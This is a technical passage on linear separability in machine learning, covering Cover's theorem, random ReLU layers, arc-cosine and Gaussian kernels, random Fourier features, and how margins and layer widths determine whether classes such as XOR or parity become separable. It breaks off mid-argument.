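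Further alignments can only lower the number of separable labellings. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves, without assuming general position, that L(n, d + 1) is an upper bound for any n points in d dimensions when offsets are allowed. Häberle and Bölcskei argue that real data usually violate the assumption of general position because they lie close to sets of lower dimension. In a simple example from their paper, the points lie on the two coordinate axes of the plane. A line through the origin can then separate only 4 labellings, one for each way of making one half of each axis positive, compared with 200 for a hundred points in general position.

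Popular versions of the theorem often omit this condition. Levin states the theorem for points in general position but then concludes that adding enough dimensions makes almost any configuration separable, "regardless of how entangled it was", which is true only if the points are also in general position in the larger space. Advani, Crim and O'Hagan (2020), in *Random Projections and Dimension Reduction*, call data in a high-dimensional feature space "highly likely to be separable", but they are describing kernel methods, whose feature maps are usually nonlinear. Chen and colleagues cite the theorem to support a linear up-projection, for which the condition fails if there are more than d points.

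### What a nonlinear map changes

Cover extended his theorem to nonlinear boundaries. Suppose that a function φ maps each point to a vector of m measurements, and that any m or fewer of these vectors are linearly independent. Hyperplanes through the origin of the measurement space can then separate L(n, m) labellings of the points. In the original space, the corresponding boundaries may be curved.

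For points in the plane, the measurements 1, x₁ and x₂ give straight-line boundaries. Adding x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² makes six measurements, and the boundaries become conic sections such as circles, ellipses and hyperbolas. If no six of the hundred points lie on a common conic, the number of separable labellings rises from 9,902 to 150,898,640. With these six measurements the four XOR points are linearly independent, so all 16 of their labellings are separable. Using all products of the coordinates up to degree 9 gives 55 measurements and makes 84 percent of the labellings of a hundred suitably general points separable. Degree 13 gives 105 measurements, which make all 2¹⁰⁰ labellings of such points separable.

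The number of measurements isn't always a reliable guide to how many points a map can separate. In *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) define the capacity of a map as the largest n for which at least half of all labellings are separable for almost every placement of n points. They prove that it equals twice the smallest number of dimensions spanned by the image of any region of positive volume. For smooth functions such as polynomials and cosines, the image of a small region spans as many dimensions as the image of the whole input space.

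In a region where the same units are active, a ReLU layer is a linear map plus a shift, so the images of d-dimensional inputs from that region span at most d + 1 dimensions. Häberle and Bölcskei's definition of capacity covers the unfavourable case in which all the data fall into one such region, so a ReLU layer's capacity is at most 2(d + 1), whatever its width. A wide ReLU layer can do much better on data that its units' hyperplanes cut into many pieces.

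### Random labels and real classes

Turning Cover's count into a probability of separation requires assuming that every labelling is equally likely. The article *curse of dimensionality*, on the pattern-recognition site 37steps, says this assumption never holds in practice and calls the theory almost useless for pattern recognition.

The objection is right about the probabilities. Suppose that a hundred points in the plane form two clusters, one for each class, on opposite sides of a line. The line separates the classes, although a random labelling of the points would have only an 8 in 10²⁷ chance of being separable. Conversely, two particular classes may be inseparable even when a random labelling would probably be separable. But if n is at most the number of dimensions and the points are in general position, every labelling is separable, including the true one, so the objection doesn't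 apply.

### Fitting a sample and predicting new points

All of these numbers concern a fixed sample. If every labelling of the sample has a separating hyperplane, a linear classifier can fit meaningless labels as perfectly as the correct ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the classifier has learned anything about the classes.

Cover's report also asks when a separated sample determines the label of a new point. He calls the point ambiguous if one hyperplane that fits the sample gives it one label and another gives it the other. By the argument behind the recursion, this happens exactly when some hyperplane that fits the sample passes through the new point. The number of labellings for which the point is ambiguous is therefore L(n, d − 1), and their share of the separable labellings is

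L(n, d − 1) / L(n, d)

For large d, the share of separable labellings that leave the new point's label open is close to 1 until n reaches 2d, and then falls as 1/(n/d − 1). At n = 3d the share is still one half, although a random labelling is almost never separable by then. It falls to 10 percent at n = 11d, which is 110,000 labelled points for 10,000 features.

Adding features thus makes the sample easier to separate and the labels of new points harder to determine. The table shows both effects for a hundred points in suitably general position in the plane, using polynomial features.

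| Highest degree | Features | Separable labellings | Separable labellings that leave a new point ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 in 10²⁷ | 2% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 in 10²² | 5% |
| 9 | 55 | 84% | 94% |
| 13 | 105 | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the hundred points and the new one are linearly independent after the map, so a linear classifier can fit any labelling of the sample and give the new point either label. The sample alone therefore doesn't determine that label, and the same is true for any feature map that puts n + 1 points in general position in more than n dimensions.

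A classifier trained on such features can still predict well. Cover's calculation does not take into account that points of one class tend to lie close together, or that some training methods place the hyperplane midway between the classes. Suppose the classes form two tight clusters far apart and a new point falls inside one of them. With enough features, some hyperplane fits the whole sample and still gives the new point the wrong label, so the point counts as ambiguous. The hyperplane with the widest margin will usually label it correctly, provided the feature map keeps nearby points close together.

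## What does a nonlinear layer do that a random matrix cannot?

A random matrix followed by ReLU can make the XOR points linearly separable, which no matrix can do alone. The layer shortens distances by amounts that depend on the angle between the points. In a very wide layer, the distance between two XOR points of the same class shrinks by a larger factor than the distance between points of opposite classes, so the convex hulls of the two classes, which intersected before the layer, no longer do.

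### One unit and four points

In a random ReLU layer without offsets, each unit has a row g = (g₁, g₂) of independent standard Gaussian numbers and sends x to ReLU(⟨g, x⟩). Scaling the outputs by √(2/m) again keeps squared lengths unchanged on average.

A row (g₁, g₂) of the matrix gives the two points of a class opposite values, and ReLU replaces the negative one with zero. This moves the midpoint of class A from 0 to |g₁ + g₂|/2 and that of class B to |g₁ − g₂|/2. With the row (1, 2), for example, class A gives 3 and 0, class B gives 0 and 1, and the midpoints are 1.5 and 0.5.

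The two hulls could still cross somewhere other than at their midpoints. To rule that out, we need the distances between all four outputs, and for those we need the inner products.

### The arc-cosine kernel

The inner product of the layer's outputs for x and y is 2/m times the sum of ReLU(⟨g, x⟩)·ReLU(⟨g, y⟩) over all units. As m grows, it approaches an average over g, which Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, worked out exactly:

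k(x, y) = (|x||y|/π)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between x and y in radians. This function is a kernel because it gives the inner product of x and y after a feature map, without computing the features. In this case, the features are the outputs of infinitely many random units. Cho and Saul call the function an arc-cosine kernel.

The formula needs only one integral. The part of g that lies in the plane of x and y has a uniformly random direction φ and, independently, a length r whose square averages 2. If we measure φ from x, then ⟨g, x⟩ = r|x| cos φ and ⟨g, y⟩ = r|y| cos(φ − θ). Both are positive when φ lies between θ − π/2 and π/2, an arc of width π − θ. Twice the average product is therefore

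(2|x||y|/π) ∫ cos φ cos(φ − θ) dφ

over that arc. The integrand equals ½ cos θ + ½ cos(2φ − θ), and its two terms integrate to ½(π − θ) cos θ and ½ sin θ, which gives the kernel.

Without ReLU, every direction φ would count, and the result would be the ordinary inner product |x||y| cos θ. *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) compares how the two formulas depend on the angle. They agree when θ = 0, so the layer preserves lengths. They differ most for opposite points. The ordinary inner product of x and −x is −|x|², but k(x, −x) = 0 because no unit is active for both.

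A layer with m units only approximates the kernel, with an error of order 1/√m. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) plots samples from a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units alongside the theoretical curve.

All four XOR points have length √2, so the kernel is 2 for a point with itself, 2/π ≈ 0.637 for perpendicular points and 0 for opposite points. The squared distances follow from |x|² + |y|² − 2k(x, y):

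| | Random matrix alone | Random matrix and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a class | 8 | 4 |
| Squared distance between classes | 4 | 2.73 |
| Squared distance between the hulls | 0 | 0.73 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.43 |

The midpoints are now the closest points of the two hulls. If p is a weighted average of class A's two outputs, with weights a and 1 − a, then |p|² = 2a² + 2(1 − a)², which is smallest at a = ½, where it equals 1. The same holds for class B, and any point of one hull has inner product 0.637 with any point of the other. The squared distance between the hulls is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.637 = 0.73, so they are 0.85 apart and the margin is half that.

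The separating hyperplane corresponds to a bent boundary in the original plane, made up of the two coordinate axes. The hyperplane's score for an input x is proportional to k(a, x) + k(−a, x) − k(b, x) − k(−b, x), where a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1). The sum k(a, x) + k(−a, x) decreases as the angle between x and a grows from 0 to 90 degrees. The score is therefore positive when x is closer in angle to the diagonal through class A than to the one through class B, that is, when x₁x₂ is positive.

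### Why the distances change unequally

Suppose a unit's row is g, and let a = ⟨g, x⟩ and b = ⟨g, y⟩. The row −g is equally likely, so we can add up the effects of the two rows. If a and b have the same sign, one unit outputs |a| and |b|, and the other outputs zero for both points. The total squared difference is then (a − b)², the same as for one row without ReLU. If a and b have opposite signs, each unit responds to only one of the two points, so the total is a² + b² instead of the (|a| + |b|)² that one row would give without ReLU.

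Only units whose hyperplanes pass between two points shorten the distance between them. A random hyperplane through the origin passes between them with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between the points. Let a and b be the projections of the two points onto a unit's weight vector. For (1, 1) and (−1, −1), every hyperplane passes between the points and |a| = |b|, so the squared distance halves. For perpendicular points of equal length, half of the hyperplanes pass between them, and the squared distance falls by 32 percent. In the wide limit, no squared distance can fall by more than half, since a² + b² is at least ½(|a| + |b|)².

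The squared distance between the hulls, which was 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 for the XOR inputs, is now 2.73 − 1 − 1 = 0.73.

A map with distortion ε can give the XOR points a margin of at most √(2ε). The ReLU layer has a distortion of 0.5, but much of that is an overall shrinkage that rescaling would undo. Multiplying its outputs by 1.30 makes the squared distances 6.77 within the classes and 4.62 between them, compared with 8 and 4 originally. The distortion is then 0.154 and the margin is 0.555, which equals the bound √(2 × 0.154). So no map with this distortion separates the XOR points by a wider margin, and any map with less distortion must leave a narrower one.

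Unequal changes in distance are not enough to separate the classes, because linear maps can produce them too. For example, doubling the horizontal coordinate makes the squared distance 20 within a class and 4 or 16 between classes. The average squared distance is then 10 between the classes and also 10 within each class, counting each point's distance to itself, so the squared distance between the hulls is 10 − 5 − 5 = 0. The terms cancel in this way under every linear map.

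### Why the layer needs both the matrix and the nonlinear function

ReLU alone doesn't make the XOR points linearly separable either. Applied to each coordinate, it sends class A to (1, 1) and (0, 0), and class B to (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are the corners of a square, with each class on one diagonal, so the classes still have the same midpoint.

A matrix with the two rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1), followed by ReLU, sends the points of class A to (2, 0) and (0, 2) and both points of class B to (0, 0). The line z₁ + z₂ = 1 then separates the classes. No threshold on x₁ + x₂ can do this, because the sum is 2 or −2 for class A and 0 for class B. With ReLU, z₁ + z₂ equals |x₁ + x₂|, which is 2 for both points of class A and 0 for class B.

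In an appendix, Xu and colleagues show that a nonlinear function alone also fails to separate the two whole lines that contain the XOR points. Squaring each coordinate sends both lines to the same ray. ReLU sends the line through (1, 1) to the ray of points (t, t) with t ≥ 0, and the other line to the two positive coordinate axes. (The appendix gives the whole positive quadrant as the image of the line through (1, 1), but the conclusion is the same.) No line separates these two images, because the point (½, ½) on the ray is also the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which lie on the axes.

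No linear map can make linearly inseparable classes separable, but applying a nonlinear function to the raw coordinates can separate some of them. For example, squaring each coordinate sends the lines from the origin through (1, 2) and (2, 1) to the rays through (1, 4) and (4, 1), which the diagonal separates. Whether this works depends on how the classes lie relative to the coordinate axes. Applying a Gaussian matrix first removes that dependence because its rows are equally likely to point in any direction. The kernel therefore depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them, so it stays the same when the whole data set is rotated.

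The matrix also lets the nonlinear function combine coordinates. Squaring the output of a row gives

(g₁x₁ + g₂x₂)² = g₁²x₁² + g₂²x₂² + 2g₁g₂x₁x₂

Squaring the raw coordinates does not produce the last term, which contains the product x₁x₂. Only that term varies across the XOR points, because the other two are constant.

Not every nonlinear function helps. The table compares several functions applied after a very wide random matrix, without offsets. The step function gives 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Its kernel, also from Cho and Saul, is 1 − θ/π.

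| Function | Squared distance within a class | Squared distance between classes | Squared distance between the hulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Step | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU | 4 | 2.73 | 0.73 |
| Square | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The step function fails because exactly one of x and −x activates each unit. The midpoint of each class is therefore ½ in every unit, up to the common scale, so the two hulls meet there at any width. Functions with σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as the hyperbolic tangent, fail too, because they leave both midpoints at zero. ReLU works because it equals z/2 + |z|/2. The symmetric part, |z|/2, has the same value for x and −x and produces the whole difference between the midpoints.

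### How angles contract

Dividing the kernel by |x||y| gives the cosine of the new angle θ′:

cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π

An angle of 180 degrees becomes 90, 90 becomes about 71, 60 becomes about 52, and 10 becomes 9.8. Every nonzero angle shrinks, but the angles keep their order. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein proved in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) that a finite random layer follows this rule closely for all pairs of points in a set at once, if the layer is wide enough compared with the set's Gaussian width and the points are not too close to the origin.

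Distances shrink more between points at larger angles. For two points of equal length, the squared distance falls by about 4 percent at 10 degrees, 32 percent at 90 and 50 percent at 180. Giryes and colleagues originally concluded the opposite, a result that would help classification because they expected points of one class to lie at small angles and points of different classes at large ones. *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (2019) objected to a sign error in their formula for distances. In *Correction*, Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2020) accepted that the formula was wrong and said that the error affected only one claim in the original paper.

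If two classes form tight clusters at a wide angle, a random ReLU layer brings the clusters closer together. For example, if each class is a single unit vector and the two vectors are perpendicular, the margin falls from 0.71 to 0.58. The layer helps when the classes are arranged like the XOR points, with members of the same class on opposite sides of the origin.

That cost has a limit. Let w be the normal vector of length 1 of a hyperplane that separates the inputs with margin γ, and give the unit with row g a readout weight proportional to ⟨g, w⟩. The rows g and −g then contribute

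⟨g, w⟩·ReLU(⟨g, x⟩) − ⟨g, w⟩·ReLU(−⟨g, x⟩) = ⟨g, w⟩⟨g, x⟩

which averages to ⟨w, x⟩. In the wide limit, this readout reproduces every original score. With the layer's scaling, its weight vector has length √2 instead of 1, so the margin is at least γ/√2. Two classes that consist of one point each, x and −x, reach this limit. A wide random ReLU layer can therefore turn a margin of zero into a positive one, but it can't reduce a positive margin by more than 29 percent.

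### Stacking random layers

When the outputs of one random ReLU layer pass through another, the angle rule applies again. The table shows how the XOR points change through several very wide layers.

| ReLU layers | Angle within a class | Angle between classes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180° | 90° | 0 |
| 1 | 90° | 71° | 0.43 |
| 2 | 71° | 60° | 0.41 |
| 3 | 60° | 53° | 0.38 |
| 10 | 31° | 29° | 0.24 |

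The first layer creates the margin and each later layer reduces it. After many layers, any angle between two inputs is close to 3π radians divided by the number of layers, or about 5 degrees after a hundred layers.

Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, describe the limit as a collapse in which all inputs of the same length end up at a single point. They argue that this is a bad starting point for training. The gradient for a unit's weights is proportional to the previous layer's output, so if that output is nearly the same for every input, training can move the weights only along roughly one line. They note that one can prevent the collapse by adding batch normalization (which standardizes each unit's values across a batch of inputs) or by drawing each filter's weights so that they add up to zero. Either change instead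 makes inputs nearly perpendicular in deep layers.

A smaller margin doesn't always mean a worse classifier. Cho and Saul applied their kernels repeatedly to imitate layers and used them in support vector machines, without drawing any random weights. They tested these classifiers on two sets of small images. The first task was to decide whether a rectangle was wider than it was tall. Error rates ranged from 22.36 to 25.64 percent, depending on the kernel and the number of layers, compared with 24.04 percent for the best earlier support vector machine and 22.50 percent for a deep belief net, an early type of deep network. The second task was to decide whether a white region was convex. Error rates ranged from 17.15 to 20.51 percent, compared with 19.13 percent for the best earlier support vector machine and 18.63 percent for the deep belief net. Kernels with several layers often did better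 than those with one.

### When a random ReLU layer barely changes the geometry

The angle rule assumes that every unit receives the whole input. In a convolutional layer, each unit receives only a small patch of an image, and the layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, to every patch. Nachum and colleagues studied how random filters affect the cosine ρ of the angle between two images. Without a nonlinear function, a version of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma holds and the layer roughly preserves ρ. With ReLU, the average output cosine lies between max(ρ, 0) and (1 + ρ)/2. Both bounds are attainable, and the arc-cosine rule lies between them.

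They then passed 200 random pairs of images from each of several data sets through a random layer with 100 filters. Gaussian noise inputs followed the arc-cosine rule. Pairs of photographs and of greyscale clothing pictures kept nearly the same cosine, and a straight line with slope 0.97 fitted the results.

Natural images consist largely of nearly uniform patches. Two uniform grey patches differ in brightness but not in direction, so the angle between them is zero and ReLU doesn't change it. ReLU reduces angles mainly in patches that contain the boundary of a shape, and these make up a small part of the image if the shapes are large. Differences in colour could also reduce angles, even in uniform patches. A pure red and a pure green image are perpendicular in every patch, and their output cosine is 1/π, as the arc-cosine rule predicts. But in typical photographs the three colour channels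 are nearly parallel, at angles of about 12.5 degrees in a sample of 10,000 ImageNet images.

A random convolutional ReLU layer is therefore close to a near-isometry on such images, so by the bound on near-isometries it can do little to separate classes that were not already linearly separable. This result depends on preprocessing, however. Nachum and colleagues note that the common practice of subtracting the mean from the images makes the contraction sharper.

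### What a layer without offsets cannot separate

A random ReLU layer without offsets fails to separate some simple classes at any width. One example is the six corners of a regular hexagon centred on the origin, with the classes alternating so that opposite corners belong to different classes. Suppose that a linear readout of the layer's outputs gives every point of class A a positive score and every point of class B a negative one. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the score of x minus the score of −x is a linear function of x with no constant term. This function must be positive at every point x of class A, because −x belongs to class B. But the three points of class A add up to zero, so the function's values at those points also add up to zero, which is a contradiction.

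Three units with offsets are enough to separate the hexagon's two classes. If the corners have length 1, take one unit for each corner a of class A, computing ReLU(⟨a, x⟩ − ½). The inner product is 1 at a itself, ½ at its two neighbours and negative at the other three corners, so the unit outputs ½ at a and 0 at the other five. The sum of the three outputs is ½ for class A and 0 for class B. This construction uses the positions of the points. A random layer has to be wide enough to contain, by chance, units that work similarly.

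## Which part of the case for wide random layers does the lemma support?

The lemma supports the claim that a random matrix preserves most of the data's geometry. Its proof method also shows that a random nonlinear layer of finite width closely approximates its kernel. Neither the lemma nor its proof shows that the kernel separates the classes with a margin, because that depends on the points' positions and labels.

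### Preserved distances and lost margins

A random matrix can preserve lengths, distances and inner products with small errors, which is useful when the matrix is frozen because training can't correct its distortions. Preserving this geometry doesn't help separate the classes, since a near-isometry can give classes that were inseparable before only a small margin.

The same is true of some nonlinear layers. Dirksen and colleagues prove that a random ReLU layer roughly preserves distances if it is wide and its offsets, which are uniform between −λ and λ, have a large enough range. Their formula for the average product of two ReLU outputs also gives the size of the error. If λ is well above the typical size of ⟨g, x⟩, the average squared distance after the layer is about

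|x − y|²(1 − 0.27|x − y|/λ)

Long distances shrink by a larger fraction than short ones, and this gives the XOR points a margin of about 0.47/√λ. With λ = 10, squared distances fall by 5 to 8 percent and the margin is 0.15. With λ = 100, they fall by less than 1 percent and the margin is 0.05. Widening the range of the offsets therefore preserves distances better but reduces the margin.

### Random Fourier features

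The Gaussian kernel k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/2) is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its feature space has infinitely many dimensions. A classifier can use the kernel without computing these features, but it has to evaluate the kernel for many pairs of points, which is slow for large data sets. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, Rahimi and Recht replaced the kernel with a finite number of random features, now known as random Fourier features.

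Their construction draws a Gaussian matrix with r rows. For each row g, the layer outputs cos⟨g, x⟩ and sin⟨g, x⟩, both divided by √r, so its width is m = 2r. Because cos α cos β + sin α sin β = cos(α − β), the inner product of the outputs for x and y is the average of

cos⟨g, x − y⟩

over the r rows. The number ⟨g, x − y⟩ is Gaussian with variance |x − y|², and the average cosine of a Gaussian number with variance s² is exp(−s²/2). Each row therefore gives an independent estimate of k(x, y) that is correct on average. Other kernels that depend only on x − y work the same way, with rows drawn from the kernel's Fourier transform instead of a Gaussian distribution.

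The estimates all lie between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality, a bound for averages of bounded independent numbers, applies. The chance that the average misses k(x, y) by ε or more is at most 2exp(−rε²/2). A union bound over the n(n − 1)/2 pairs then shows that all of them are accurate to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

r ≥ 2 ln(n²/δ)/ε²

For 10,000 points, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this gives 4,606 rows and a width of 9,212.

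This is the lemma's proof with the Gaussian kernel as the average instead of the ordinary squared distance. The bound for one pair and the union bound hardly change. The argument shows that a layer of moderate width is close to its average, whatever that average is, but it can't show that the average is good for classification.

In the lemma, ε is a fraction of each squared distance, but here it is an absolute error in a kernel value between 0 and 1, so a pair with a kernel value of 0.01 may get an estimate of 0.1.

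Rahimi and Recht also give a version that uses √2·cos(⟨g, x⟩ + b), with b uniform between 0 and 2π. This is a random nonlinear layer in the usual sense. Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, point out that this version is more widely used but has higher variance for the Gaussian kernel. For a layer of width m, the variance of the estimate of a kernel value k is (1 − k²)²/m with cosines and sines, and ½(1 + (1 − k²)²)/m with offsets. These variances are nearly equal for distant points. For identical points, the variance is 1/(2m) with offsets but zero with cosines and sines, because cos² + sin² = 1.

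Another bound by Rahimi and Recht covers every pair of points in a bounded region at once, but the number of rows grows in proportion to d instead of log n. For a region of diameter 10 in 784 dimensions, with the same ε and δ, their formula gives about 8.2 million rows, compared with 4,606 for 10,000 given points. Sutherland and Schneider tightened this bound.

### What changes for ReLU

With ReLU, the average is the arc-cosine kernel of the previous section. Each unit contributes 2·ReLU(⟨g, x⟩)·ReLU(⟨g, y⟩), which is unbounded, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. But large values are exponentially rare, because each contribution is at most twice the absolute value of the product of two Gaussian variables. Bernstein's inequality covers this case and gives the same order of width when ε is small.

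*FlyPrompt* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument for a random layer on top of a frozen pre-trained network. Its lemma covers ReLU and requires a width of order ln(n²/δ)/ε² for all pairs. Nachum and colleagues prove a similar bound, in which the width depends on the magnitude of the input patches, for convolutional layers and any activation function that is zero at zero and has limited steepness. Doubling the input values quadruples the kernel values, so when ε is small, keeping the same absolute error takes sixteen times as many filters.

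A ReLU layer also gives noisier estimates of squared length than a linear layer. For a point of length 1, the estimate from a single ReLU unit has variance 5, compared with 2 for a linear unit. A ReLU layer therefore needs about 2.5 times as many units to get the same typical error.

Errors accumulate over several random layers. *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* (2016) shows that a width of order depth²·log(|S|/δ)/ε² is enough for a deep random ReLU network to match its kernel, where |S| is the number of nodes in a diagram of the network's architecture. This bound requires ε to be smaller than about 1/depth. For a general class of activation functions, the paper's bound grows exponentially with depth. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) also approximates the inner products in a deep ReLU network, in this case without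 offsets, and requires ε to be below ln 2 divided by twice the number of layers.

### How many features keep a kernel's margin

Suppose the classes have a margin γ in the kernel's feature space, where every point has length 1. The lemma's usual role of reducing dimension is useful here, because the feature space may have infinitely many dimensions. Blum describes work with Nina Balcan and Santosh Vempala showing that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a random projection to order γ⁻² log(1/(tδ)) dimensions keeps the classes separable with margin γ/2, except for a fraction t of the points. So a kernel with a wide margin amounts to a fairly small set of features.

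Carrying out the projection would require computing the kernel's features, which kernels are meant to avoid. Blum's simplest alternative draws unlabelled examples x₁, …, x_s from the data and uses the kernel values k(x, x₁), …, k(x, x_s) as the features of x. It is enough to take

s = (8/t)(1/γ² + ln(1/δ))

For γ = 0.1 and t = δ = 0.01, this is about 83,700 examples. The proof splits the separator's normal vector into a part that the sampled points can represent and a remainder. While the remainder matters for more than a fraction t of the data, each new example has a probability of at least t of reducing the remainder's squared length by γ²/4. That squared length starts at no more than 1, so this can happen at most 4/γ² times. A standard random projection can then reduce the number of features from s to order γ⁻² log(1/(tδ)).

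Blum also shows that no method can do this for every kernel without using the data. His counterexample is a kernel on bit strings that distinguishes the classes only on a small, randomly chosen set of strings, where all the data lie. An algorithm that evaluates the kernel on strings chosen without the data will almost certainly miss that set and get no information about the classes. Blum left open whether a map for common kernels, such as the Gaussian, can be chosen without the data.

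Random Fourier features are such a map. The simplest way to show that they keep the margin is to require every kernel value to be accurate to within γ², as in the earlier condition on inner products. For 10,000 points and γ = 0.1, this takes about 460,000 rows. Following the separator instead requires far fewer. Let p and q be the closest points of the two hulls in the kernel's feature space. The separator's normal (p − q)/(2γ) is a weighted sum of the data points' features, and the absolute values of its weights add up to 1/γ. If we use the same weights with the random features, each row gives an estimate of a point's score that has variance at most 1 and absolute value at most 1/γ. Bernstein's inequality and a union bound over the n points then show that

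r ≥ (32/3)γ⁻² ln(2n/δ)

rows keep every score within γ/2 of its value under the kernel. In the example, that is about 15,500 rows.

In Rahimi and Recht's experiments, the necessary width varied a lot between tasks. On the Adult data set, which has 32,000 examples, a linear classifier on 500 random rows had a test error of 14.9 percent and took 9 seconds to train. An exact kernel support vector machine had an error of 15.1 percent and took 7 minutes. On the Forest Cover data set, which has 522,000 examples, 5,000 rows gave an error of 11.6 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for the exact machine. Rahimi and Recht attribute such gaps to tasks that depend on memorizing many training points instead of interpolating between them.

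### The margin depends on the labels

Some kernels give any two disjoint finite classes a positive margin. *On the Approximation Properties of Random ReLU Features* (2018) notes that the kernel spaces of Gaussian random Fourier features are universal, meaning their functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily closely. These spaces therefore always contain a function close to 1 on one class and close to −1 on the other. But universality doesn't guarantee a margin of any particular size, and the margin determines how wide the layer has to be.

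Parity is a simple example of a tiny margin. Take all 2^d points whose coordinates are 1 or −1, and put a point in class A if it has an even number of negative coordinates and in class B otherwise. For d = 2, these are the XOR points. Changing the signs of any two coordinates leaves the classes and all distances unchanged, and such changes can carry any point to any other point of its class. By this symmetry, the closest points of the two hulls are the class means. For a row g, the means of the cosine and sine features differ by

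2·|sin g₁ · sin g₂ · … · sin g_d|

Each squared sine averages (1 − e⁻²)/2 ≈ 0.43 over random rows, so the margin under the Gaussian kernel is 0.43^(d/2). The table compares this margin with the number of rows that keeps every kernel value accurate to within 0.1 with 99 percent probability.

| Coordinates d | Points | Margin | Rows for kernel values within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.43 | 1,476 |
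| 4 | 16 | 0.19 | 2,031 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.015 | 3,694 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.00023 | 6,467 |

From the table's first row to its last, the width needed to approximate the kernel grows about fourfold, while the margin shrinks by a factor of nearly 2,000. With 20 coordinates, 6,467 random rows approximate the kernel to within 0.1 at about 550 billion pairs of points, but that error is far too large to preserve the margin. The bound based on the separator requires 3.9 billion rows. In fact, 524,288 rows are enough to make all the points linearly independent with probability 1, and therefore separable under any labelling, but that means one output per data point.

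The margin depends on how the points are labelled. When the points are scaled to length 1, each coordinate is 1/√20 or −1/√20, and the margin for parity falls to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the label is instead the sign of the first coordinate, the margin is 0.14. The points, the distances between them and the kernel are the same in both cases, so no result about preserved distances can distinguish the two.

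A layer of this kind can separate the parity classes with a single row. With 20 coordinates of 1 or −1, setting every entry of the row g to π/2 makes cos⟨g, x⟩ equal to 1 on class A and −1 on class B. Someone who knows the labels can choose that row, but a random draw is very unlikely to land near it.

For the arc-cosine kernel without offsets, the margin can be exactly zero, as it is for parity with three coordinates. Opposite points belong to different classes and the points of each class add up to zero, so the hexagon argument from the previous section applies, and a random layer cannot separate the classes at any width.

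Some functions that a single trained unit computes exactly are also hard to approximate with random features. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) considers approximating one ReLU unit, with a suitable offset, by a weighted sum of random features. With high probability, any close approximation requires either the number of features or the largest readout weight to grow exponentially with d.

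FlyPrompt sends each input to one of several specialized modules, chosen by a linear readout on a random layer. Yan and colleagues bound how much worse the learned readout is than the best possible readout on the same features. One term in their bound, of order √(log n/m), comes from approximating the kernel and shrinks as the layer widens. To bound how often the two readouts choose different modules, they assume that the best readout scores its chosen module above the others by a fixed margin γ, and the resulting bound is proportional to 1/γ². Widening the random layer does not provide this margin. The theorem also does not establish whether the best readout chooses the right modules.

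### Reducing the dimension before memorizing labels

The lemma can still help a classifier if a later part of the network fits the labels. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, ask how many parameters a ReLU network needs to memorize the labels of n points robustly, which means giving each point's label to every input within a certain radius of it. They express this radius as a fraction ρ of half the smallest distance between points with different labels. If ρ were above 1, the balls around two such points could overlap, and no function could give both labels to an input in the overlap.

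The first layer of their network projects the data onto an m-dimensional subspace, without rescaling. Projection shortens distances, but a strengthened version of the lemma guarantees a subspace in which points with different labels stay sufficiently far apart. The radius of each ball doesn't grow, because a projection onto a subspace never lengthens a vector. The projected balls of differently labelled points therefore remain disjoint if

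ρ ≤ (2/5)√(m/d)

For d = 10,000 and m = 100, the limit is ρ = 0.04. If ρ is at most of order 1/√d, m can be of order log n.

In the constructions for small ρ, the later layers divide the projected space into a grid, number its cells, and look up the label for each number. This part uses the labels and is strongly nonlinear. It works as long as balls with different labels don't share a cell, so it can handle the XOR points and parity, where the convex hulls of the classes intersect. For ρ up to 1/(5n√d), the whole network needs about √n parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors and the parameters connected to the inputs, which matches the number needed to memorize the points without any robustness.

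For larger ρ, the projection has to keep more dimensions, in proportion to ρ²d. Kim and colleagues prove that for some data sets, every network that memorizes the data this robustly needs a first layer at least ρ²·min(n − 1, d) wide, whether or not that layer is a random projection. In their example, the d unit vectors along the coordinate axes have one label and the origin has the other. A narrower first layer sends so many directions to zero that one of them leads from the ball around the origin into the ball around a unit vector. Two inputs with different labels then have the same output from the first layer, and no later layer can separate them.

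## How wide must a random nonlinear layer be to separate two classes?

The width that a random nonlinear layer needs to separate two classes depends on the gap between them, their shapes and their complexity. Four papers prove sufficient widths for one or two random layers. Their theorems cover whole classes, which may contain infinitely many points, so the separating hyperplane also correctly labels unsampled points. Let δ be the gap, meaning the smallest distance between points of opposite classes, and let η be the allowed probability that the random draw fails.

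### Cutting off one point at a time

Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022), in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, prove that one random ReLU layer can separate any two bounded classes that are a positive distance apart. For finite classes, they sort the n points of both classes by length. For each point x, they look for a unit that is positive at x and zero at every shorter point of the other class.

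Such a unit always exists. If y is a point of the other class and no longer than x, then |x − y| ≥ δ and therefore

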